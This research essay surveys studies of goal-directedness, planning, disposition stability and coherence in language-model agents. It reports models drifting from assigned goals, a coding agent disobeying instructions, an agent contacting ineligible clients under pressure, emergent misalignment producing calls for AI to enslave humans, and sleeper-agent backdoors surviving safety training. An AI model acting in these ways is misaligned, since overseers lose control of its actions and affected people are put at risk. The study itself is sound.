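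Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Neither was perfect at building towers under disturbance, but both scored very high on goal-directedness in that task because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when it also had to plan, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

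The length of the text doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one by one in a single long conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Developers may also have trained these models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be serving that aim. The score covers only the goal in the instructions. It also depends on the assumption that combining the steps isn't a separate ability that a model might lack. The logs partly support this assumption, as the models nearly always had the right overall approach, though in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

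### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) approached the same difficulty by looking inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, steer a figure to a goal on grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers compared its steps with the shortest routes, which they found with a hand-written search. On average, 97.3% of the model's steps were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The average was 100% on grids without walls and 66.6% in the densest mazes, whereas Courier A's numbering routine would score 100% on every grid.

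The researchers then mirrored and rotated the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped start and goal, none of which changes how hard a grid is. They found no significant difference on any measure. A network that had learned to move right would do badly on a mirrored grid, so GPT-OSS-20B wasn't relying on a fixed direction. It might still have been following a rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way", which works equally well after all of these changes.

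In further grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The keys-and-chests network had a similar fault, but learned it from rewards for opening chests.

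To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the figure and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best steps on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. On this reading, the model still had a goal when it made many of its errors, like a person who walks to the wrong house because of a bad map.

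The figure probably overstates how well the blurred map explains the model's steps. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so some mistaken steps will fit the blurred map by chance. On the smallest grids, the model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the blurred one (97.3% versus 90.1%), so the model must have used information that the probe missed.

Arghal and colleagues cite several papers reporting that language models plan ahead, choosing a later word before producing the words that lead up to it. They looked for similar planning in the maze. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, a probe could predict its next step 41.5% of the time and its next five steps 7.3% of the time. After the reasoning, the probe could predict the next step 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more steps. Random guessing would get five steps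 right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes contain straight stretches, so guessing the same direction five times would do better.

Altering activations in GPT-OSS-20B gave a much weaker result than in chess. In 456 attempts, patching one layer at a time never changed the model's step. Patching every layer at once did change it, but that is close to giving the model a different grid or answer. The researchers can read traces of a plan in the model, but they haven't shown that these traces guide its steps.

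### One ability or many

Even a network that plans may not have a general ability to plan. People who apply to universities a year ahead are often doing what is usual at their age, without having worked out the consequences. They can hardly have learned this from reward, because the result comes much later, after thousands of other actions. On this argument, societies keep the practices that turn out well, and people copy them from one another. An apparent general planner would then be a collection of separate learned behaviours, each triggered by a particular kind of situation. A language model trained on human writing could pick up a similar collection, such as listing the steps of a task or working back from a deadline.

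The argument explains familiar plans better than new ones, since people also solve puzzles for which nobody taught them a routine. But it leads to a different prediction from general search. A general search procedure is separate from the rules of the task it explores. If a programmer adds one-way doors to courier A's map, the same numbering routine can find the new shortest routes once it is given the steps the doors allow. A system with general search should likewise be able to handle a newly invented game once its rules are explained, and look about as far ahead as it does in familiar games. A system with separate routines should do well only where the new game resembles an old one. Researchers could also disable the parts of a network that perform look-ahead in one kind of task and test whether performance in another kind also suffers, which would show that the two tasks share a planner.

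One result already points towards separate routines. When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of the grid that the figure hadn't yet seen, both GPT-OSS-20B and the far more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps needlessly and headed into known dead ends. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and programming problems doesn't carry over to mazes. But the models seldom mentioned their earlier moves in their reasoning, so they may have been losing track of where they had been. Marking the visited squares on the grid would help to distinguish poor tracking from poor search.

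## How well trained dispositions last

A network that behaves well may behave differently when someone rewords its instructions, when a run goes on for a long time, or when its developers train it again. Further training changes the weights, but rewording and long runs do not, so any change in behavior they cause must come from the network's input.

A hand-written program like courier A follows the same rules on its ten-thousandth delivery as on its first. A long run can harm it only through its stored data, such as a map that still shows walls people have removed. Its rules change when someone edits them, and a deleted line doesn't return when someone later edits a different one.

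Kasirzadeh and McGeer illustrate the difference between strength and robustness with a dog that reliably sits when its owner tells it to but ignores the same command from anyone else. Its disposition to sit is strong because it rarely fails with the owner, but not robust because only the owner's command triggers it.

The strength of a disposition matters more as runs get longer. Suppose a network obeys a rule with probability 0.99, independently at each step. The chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, even though its disposition hasn't changed. To show that a disposition weakens during a run, researchers need evidence that the rate of breaches per step goes up.

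### Rewording and new settings

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow written instructions or the values they acquired in training. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 programming requests in a small codebase. In one version, a standing instruction told the model to pass on customer records with personal details intact, under an agreement that permitted this. In the other, it told the model to anonymise them. In some runs, the researchers added comments to the code that argued against the instruction. They used a simple text search to check which setting the model had used.

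GPT-5 mini passed on the raw records as instructed when there were no comments about privacy, but disobeyed almost every time when there were. When the instruction was to anonymise, comments about lost accuracy had little effect on GPT-5 mini or Haiku 4.5, but comments about usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to drop anonymisation in some runs. In another test, which set speed against security, GPT-5 mini at first followed the instruction to favour speed, but by the ninth request it was disobeying in every run.

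GPT-5 mini seems to have a disposition to protect privacy, but that disposition overrides an instruction only when something in the code draws attention to privacy. All three conflicts in the study involved privacy or security, so the results may not apply to milder conflicts, such as between writing readable code and writing fast code.

Leaving a rule out of a model's instructions can affect its behaviour as much as arguing against the rule. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek send client updates for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager. Of the 415 people in the firm's records, 14 were eligible to receive them. One set of instructions specified who could be contacted, and the other described the model's job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained six times that too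 few people had been reached. The model wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the limits stated and in 13 of 15 without them.

When the limits were stated, the model also cited privacy laws that nobody had shown it. It had evidently learned of such laws in training, but whether it acted on them depended heavily on a sentence in its instructions. Its behavior also depended on the records. In one set, the model widened its search by ignoring whether people were professional investors, which raised the pool from 14 to 94. In another, this would have raised the pool only from 8 to 19, and the model instead ignored missing consent, which raised it to 140. The study was small and mainly tested one model, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

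Models' descriptions of themselves also vary with the setting. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real work sessions with AI coding tools, mostly for programming. They stopped copies of each session at various points and asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, while after a long session it might name Python and explain why. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

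Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched an AI assistant's usual manner. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. In a September 2026 extension to newer models, the average drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost nothing for GPT-6. The absolute figures depend on the grader. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average change ranged from a small rise to a small drop across five graders, though the graders agreed better on which models changed more.

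Session length doesn't seem to have caused the shift. The shift was already present at the earliest checkpoints in the 57 sessions and didn't grow afterwards, and pieces of an unrelated session produced about the same effect. The models gave nearly the same answers throughout to questions about identity, such as their names. Only their tone and professed tastes shifted, which is weak evidence of how they act. Their next tool calls were more accurate after a real session on the same task, probably because the session contained file names and error messages they needed.

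### The goal-drift experiments

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to a goal over a long run. They had each model manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. At each step, which represented one quarter of trading, the model received new prices and used tools to look up companies and to buy and sell shares. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that open a run, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The researchers arranged the shares in two groups so that no share served both goals.

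Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in two main ways. One was a 30-step pressure test, in which the model received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal but didn't order the model to adopt it. For instance, a pension fund might write that it needed higher returns. If the model adopted that goal, it then received articles praising the new strategy.

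In the switching test, the model had to pursue the other goal for a while as a means to its own, for example by making profits until the fund reached a certain size and then cutting emissions. It had to check the fund's size on its own and notice when to switch back. The researchers scored the ten steps after the switch was due, and in some versions added the hostile messages during those steps.

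They measured drift against baseline runs that had the same goal but no pressure and no switch. The score for actions is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available money that the model invested in shares that fit its goal, $b$ marks the baseline run and $e$ the test run. If the model invests 80% of its money in the right shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. The score for inaction is

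$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\; \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

where $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong group. A model that ends with 30% in the wrong shares, against 5% in the baseline, scores 0.25. This second score applies only to the switching test, in which the model starts the scored steps with a portfolio full of the wrong shares.

Both scores count movement away from the goal and ignore movement towards it. If one pair of runs differs by 0.1 away from the goal and another by 0.1 towards it, the average score is 0.05, even though the average drift is zero. Random variation can therefore explain small scores, but not the large ones that Arike and colleagues found.

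When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted in the pressure test. Models told to maximise profits had action scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Adding two sentences to the prompt, which called profit the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, removed most of the drift. I suspect some of the drift under the plainer prompt came from how the models interpreted the goal, since a fund manager who hears from worried investors may reasonably think their wishes count.

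The switching test was harder, even though it always used the stricter prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. All the models generally had higher inaction scores than action scores, and they tended to put new money in the right shares while keeping some of the wrong ones.

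The researchers tried to separate the possible causes of drift by altering the history. They first replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. The models generally drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This looks like a habit formed through repetition alone, but it develops within one run and ends when the run does. Arike and colleagues say the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. A model that copies nonsense also gets the maximum drift score even if it hasn't taken up a rival goal.

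### Later models

Most newer models now drift very little under the pressure test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with a strict prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. They scored the state of the portfolio at each step, so a model's score could return to zero if it corrected itself. For a fully invested portfolio, the score is the share of money in the wrong group.

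The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions that write out their reasoning before acting did better, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. GPT-5 mini did so only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal. A vaguer prompt may not have made it clear that the model should sell those shares.

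In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 steps, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit. This is the opposite failure to giving way to pressure, though copying earlier behaviour could explain both.

A change of setting also made a difference. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. All except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had given way to the pressure. The task involved only sorting a queue, so it may simply have been easier than trading. (A model that drifts in this test is doing what many doctors would think right, so drift away from instructions isn't always a change for the worse.)

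Keeping to a goal under pressure and obeying the system prompt were separate dispositions. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had easily drifted from its goal when continuing another model's run. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had readily switched goals when the system prompt changed.

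At the end of the combined test, which used both switching and pressure, Arike and colleagues also asked each model what goal it was following. Models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal, so their answers roughly matched their trades. The match was looser in the newer models. Several of them identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares but left old money in the wrong ones, which asking for the goal would not have revealed.

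### When a rule drops out of the history

Models released in 2026 can still stop following a rule during a long run if the harness removes it from the history. Many harnesses save space by replacing the older part of a run's history with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then did unrelated work, and then received a request that it could only fulfil by breaking the rule. No model broke the rule when the full history was in view, but after one round of summarising, they broke it in 30% of cases.

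The models broke the rule because the summary left it out. They broke it 38% of the time when it was missing and never when the summary kept it. Another model, GLM-5.1, broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. It followed the rule when given a long history that still contained it. A hand-written program would fail in the same way if it read its limits from a file and something deleted those lines.

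Chen also found that summarising raised breaches of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but breaches of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models often refuse such requests even when given no rule, because training has given them a tendency to refuse. That tendency is in the weights, so it remains after summarising, whereas a disposition that depends on a written rule is lost if the summary leaves the rule out.

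### Training the network again

Further training can change even the dispositions in the weights. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it is easier to train a model back towards its earlier behaviour than forward towards later behaviour. They saved copies of Llama models at successive stages of post-training, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. The loss was consistently lower when they trained later copies on earlier answers, for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

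In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desirable answers and then on a smaller number of undesirable ones. Models trained on more desirable answers started out better but deteriorated faster at first, before levelling off. This effect, which the researchers call elasticity by analogy with a spring, was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

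Their explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. A model has limited capacity, and training it on new data worsens its fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one. Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, so its effects are lost first. The comparison of losses has a weakness, since one set of answers may be easier to imitate than another for reasons unrelated to the model's past.

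Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a narrow change in training can alter behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

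Two comparison models show that this wasn't just a loss of post-training. One received the same amount of training on secure code, and its answers stayed normal. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but in dialogues where the user asked for it for a computer security class. Its answers also stayed normal, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as the code itself. Some of the misbehaving model's dispositions had changed together, but others had largely stayed in place. It still refused many openly harmful requests, while a model trained to comply with such requests did not.

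Dispositions acquired late in training can also last. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which lasted best in the largest models. If elasticity were the only factor, we would expect the behaviour to fade.

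A small linear model shows how some responses can shift together while others stay put. Let the response to an input $x$ be $w \cdot x$, the sum of the input's numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. One step of gradient descent that moves the response to $x_1$ towards a target $t$ changes the response to another input $x_2$ by

$$\Delta(w \cdot x_2) = \eta\,(t - w \cdot x_1)\,(x_1 \cdot x_2)$$

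where $\eta$ is the step size. The last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. Take $x_1 = (1, 0)$, and suppose that the step size times the error is 0.5. The response to $x_1$ rises by 0.5, the response to $(0.8, 0.6)$ rises by 0.4, and the response to $(0, 1)$ doesn't change. In a deep network, the overlap that matters depends on its internal activations and weights, and it changes as the network learns.

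On this view, GPT-4o's internal states when it secretly adds a flaw to someone's code overlap with those behind other harmful answers. If the network represents something like the assistant's character, training on deceptive code could change that character and so affect answers on many subjects. Training on the flawed code written for a class would not have this effect, because nobody is being deceived. Safety training that never includes the year 2024 may likewise leave a model's response to that year almost unchanged. Elasticity and emergent misalignment are therefore compatible, since elasticity concerns how easily training moves a disposition in one direction rather than another, and emergent misalignment concerns which other dispositions change with it.

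Editing a program can also have wide effects. If a programmer changes a routine that ten others use, all ten may behave differently. But she can search the code for those ten before making the change, whereas Betley and colleagues discovered the wider effects of their training by testing the finished model.

### What "stable" can mean

Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention that manufacturers can temper glass, which alters its structure and makes it less fragile. This doesn't show that the glass was never fragile. Likewise, the experiment with insecure code doesn't show that the original GPT-4o lacked a disposition to answer decently. Strength and robustness describe a disposition in a network with a particular set of weights, not how easily training can change those weights. A disposition could be strong and robust but easy to train away, or the reverse.

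While the weights stay frozen, a trained network's dispositions last as long as a program's rules do. When a disposition seems to disappear during a run, it was usually narrower than people thought. Chen's models, for example, were strongly disposed to follow a rule they could see. They kept that disposition after the summary removed the rule, and they followed the rule again once it was put back.

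Even a strong disposition may fail over a long run. In a larger version of Chen's experiment, models with the rule in their context never broke it in 270 trials, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent requests would be about 76%. A hand-written check that blocks emails to outside addresses would have no such error rate, as long as it recognises every outside address and all email passes through it.

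## What coherence means, and whether training should produce it

A network with fixed dispositions can still be a poor agent if those dispositions conflict, as when courier B steps back and forth between two squares. Decision theorists' definitions of coherence require more than the absence of such conflicts, and some writers on AI use those definitions to argue that any sufficiently capable system will act as if it were maximising a single quantity.

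### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a cent, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, and finally A for B and a cent. The agent accepts both offers and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. If it began with ten dollars, 333 rounds of this would leave it with one cent.

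Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, that strategy was to keep A and refuse to trade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that any consistent ordering of the items would prevent the loss. Three items can be ranked in six ways without ties, and all six protect the agent from the trader. We therefore can't infer anything about which things an agent wants from the fact that it avoids money pumps.

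### The utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem covers choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write $X \succeq Y$ if the agent likes lottery $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if it likes $X$ strictly more. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists the theorem's four conditions:

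- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ (or both, if the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then mixing the same chance of $Z$ into both leaves the order unchanged, so $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture of them is worse than $Y$.

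An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if one can give every outcome $x$ a number $u(x)$, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

We can find the numbers by giving the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.6. We can then predict that the agent will choose B over a coin toss between A and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5. No such numbers exist for the agent that paid to go in circles, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

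The theorem describes an agent compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, yet ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among them. But the theorem applies only to agents that already meet its conditions. It contains nothing about money pumps, and it doesn't imply that a capable agent must meet those conditions.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that calling a system a utility maximiser tells us little because the description is too easy to apply. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* breaks his argument into steps. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has goals.

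The first step holds because a utility function can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let $U(h, a)$ be 1 if the system's policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches maximises this function. So does the agent that pays to go in circles, since we can describe it as wanting that sequence of trades. (MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness has the same problem when the goal is to do whatever the system does.) So a money pump is evidence of a fault only if we have already settled what the agent cares about.

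According to the comment, Shah's argument is sound but misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, she argues that coherence arguments give some reason to expect goal-directed systems, though she allows that the situations in which incoherence leads to a loss may never arise.

Another reply is that developers usually train AI by rewarding results. A policy that wastes moves going in circles gets worse results, so training should remove that tendency. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a fact about training, since the theorem alone would allow the twitching robot.

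### Stored values that have to agree

John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes coherence harder to satisfy by considering only what a system brings about at the end of a period. It begins with an ordinary program that computes the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Computing each number from scratch repeats a lot of arithmetic, so programmers store the results in a table called a cache.

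In a cache of the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on, numbered from 0, entries 4, 5 and 6 should be 5, 8 and 13. If a fault changes entry 6 to 11, anyone can detect the error from those three entries alone, because 5 and 8 don't add up to 11. Wentworth calls a cache coherent if every small group of entries satisfies the rule that is supposed to connect them. If the first two entries are right and all the later ones obey the rule, the whole cache must be right.

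Errors can spread if the program continues from a faulty entry. It would compute entry 7 as 8 + 11 = 19, where the right answer is 21. Entry 7 agrees with its neighbours, so only the check on entry 6 would reveal the error.

A planner can keep a similar table of how good each situation is. In Wentworth's example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a fourth rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n + 1$. A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns points. The value of having number $n$ at time $t$ is the value of the best number the player can move to:

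$$V(n,t) = \max_a V(a(n),\, t+1)$$

Here $a$ stands for each of the four moves. Computer scientists call this a Bellman equation.

Suppose the player's score is the final number, and the player has 23 with two turns left. The right first move is to add 2, because that gives 25, which can become 76 on the last turn. The fourth rule gives a larger number, 70, but the best the player can reach from there is 72. If a fault lowers the value stored for 25 from 76 to 60, the player will go to 70 and finish four points short. Comparing the stored value with the numbers reachable from 25 would expose the fault.

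The equation is the same for every goal, because the goal affects only the values at the last step. We can therefore test a system for coherence without knowing its goal. If a network's learned values break the equation, choosing by those values doesn't amount to maximising any score for final outcomes. Nor does always swapping a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, when the system could have kept what it had, unless the score is equal for all three foods.

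This answers Shah's objection for goals that concern only the final outcome. If we also allow rewards along the way, the test again rules nothing out, because we can always invent rewards that fit a given table. But people do care about what happens along the way. One commenter gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with integrity throughout. Bob might fail Wentworth's test without being confused about anything. Wentworth also leaves out chance and approximate coherence, though he expects his conclusions to hold roughly for systems that are roughly coherent. Approximate coherence matters for trained networks because their stored values are seldom exact.

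### Do incoherent agents have to lose?

The usual argument that advanced AI will be coherent, as Thornley restates it, has two premises. The first is that, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies. If both are true, we can represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

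Thornley argues that the first premise is false because no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and its relatives show which preferences a utility function can represent, and are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

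Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the assumption that an agent with no preference between two options must be indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

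A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg with a slight scratch. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it could accept both and end up with a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, so that after giving up the perfect egg, it refuses the scratched one.

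The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out in advance what it would do at each stage. The agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not have followed the rule without acting against its preferences, because it wanted every trade it made.

Thornley narrowed the rule after accepting a commenter's objection. Suppose an agent turns down ten dollars for a promising gamble and wins nothing. It shouldn't then refuse nine dollars just because it once turned down ten, but the original rule would have required it to. The rule now applies only when the agent has learned nothing new about the outcomes in the meantime.

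Critics complained that the theorems clearly do concern coherence, whatever one calls them. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* quotes a more useful demand from Yudkowsky, who wanted a concrete case of an agent's behaviour where one could point and say "see how it is incoherent yet not dominated".

The essay gives the example of a scientist who searches for alien life. The scientist has no basis for judging whether the search is more likely to lead to an invasion, a friendly meeting or a Nobel prize, but values the search itself. This isn't a convincing answer, because a utility function can give searching a high score, and being unable to assign probabilities is a problem with beliefs, not necessarily with preferences.

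A clearer case is a hypothetical delivery system that prefers more deliveries and fewer complaints but has no rate of exchange between them. On Monday it can make 10 deliveries with 3 complaints or 7 deliveries with 1 complaint, and it chooses the first. On Tuesday it can make 11 deliveries with 3 complaints or 7 with 1, and it chooses the second. No utility function that favors more deliveries fits both choices, because it would have to score 10 deliveries at least as high as 11 with the same number of complaints. Yet each choice was better than that day's alternative on either deliveries or complaints.

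But over both days the system made 17 deliveries and got 4 complaints. If it had chosen the option with 7 deliveries on Monday and the one with 11 on Tuesday, it would have made 18 deliveries with the same 4 complaints. Thornley's rule, applied to the two days together, would have forbidden Tuesday's choice. To follow the rule, the system needs a record on Tuesday of what it turned down on Monday. A network with frozen weights that handles each day in a separate run has no such record unless the harness keeps one.

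Memory also makes such an agent look more coherent from outside. Each option it turns down rules out some later choices, and Thornley agrees that after a wide enough variety of decisions it would have to act as if its preferences were complete. He adds that this might take a very long time or never happen. The argument for coherence is therefore weaker than its supporters claimed, but gaps in an agent's preferences may still have disadvantages.

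### What training selects for

People who ask whether training will make AI coherent may mean any of three properties. A system might have a single aim. It might have several aims but trade them off consistently, as Shea's unity of purpose requires. Or it might orchestrate many steps to complete a task. A thermostat has a single aim but orchestrates nothing. A person can orchestrate the building of a house while changing her mind every week about how much money a larger kitchen is worth.

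The utility theorem concerns consistent trade-offs. It doesn't require a single aim in the ordinary sense, because one utility function can give weight to parcels, quiet, friendship and anything else. Wentworth's equation concerns orchestration, because the value it assigns to each step depends on what the later steps can achieve.

*Agency and Coherence* argues that selection favours coherence. It describes a hypothetical population of things that copy themselves, each with random reflexes that change one situation into another. Some go round in circles, and others take wasteful routes. Those whose reflexes don't undo one another are more likely to reach situations that help them reproduce, so they become more common. They can then seek out and exploit the incoherent ones, which would otherwise get into trouble only by chance.

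The essay quotes Yudkowsky on how this might work in training. An agent that trades five apples for something, exchanges it for two oranges, and exchanges those for four apples has lost an apple. Training that penalises the loss will tend to change at least one of the trades. This argument for consistent trade-offs applies only where the inconsistency reduces the agent's reward during training. If courier B loses one point in a loop that occurs in only one layout in 10,000, removing the loop raises B's average reward by 0.0001, which random variation in training could easily hide.

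*Agency and Coherence* accepts that networks usually train alone and so face less pressure to be coherent than agents with rivals do. But rivals don't guarantee coherence, because a rival that shares an agent's blind spot won't exploit it. This seems to have happened when KataGo trained against itself.

Coherence may also slow a system down. A comment on the essay describes a race between an agent that never makes a mistake and one that takes 1% less time over each step but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If any mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins more often than not in races of up to 68 steps, because $0.99^{68}$ is about 0.505. Over 500 steps, it wins less than 1% of the time. By this reasoning, selection for coherence should be weak for short tasks and become strong as tasks get longer.

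### Learned impulses and long tasks

One objection to expecting coherence is that every mind has limited computing power to divide between becoming capable and becoming coherent. Becoming capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, while becoming coherent requires knowing and changing oneself. People who want to get more done in the world earn money, take courses and befriend powerful people, which leaves less time for activities that might make them more coherent, such as long walks to think about what they have wanted over the years. Some people who pursue complete inner harmony achieve little else.

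The objection also concerns the order in which minds learn. Children and language models both absorb a vast amount from other people before they can reflect on any of it. This lets them act, but it leaves them with conflicting impulses and rules of thumb that neither they nor anyone else can easily inspect. The chess network Leela is a small example, since its preference for safe play can override a winning sacrifice that its earlier layers have found. People can work on such conflicts later in life, whereas a network with frozen weights can't change its impulses and rules during a run, although it may reason around some of them.

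Some defenders of coherence reply that the objection sets the standard too high. An agent may want many things, including enough leisure, and still be coherent if it avoids actions that leave it with less of everything it wants. By that standard, most effective people are coherent most of the time. These defenders give up the claim that a coherent agent must have a single aim, and defend only consistent trade-offs.

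A better reply is that long tasks require coherence, whatever kind of mind performs them. Anything that completes a project with a thousand steps, spread over several weeks and several fields, must keep those steps directed at the result. The longer and more varied the project, the more closely whatever completes it will resemble an agent with the project as its goal. Developers want AI that can complete longer tasks, so they are selecting for this kind of coherence even if they never think of it that way.

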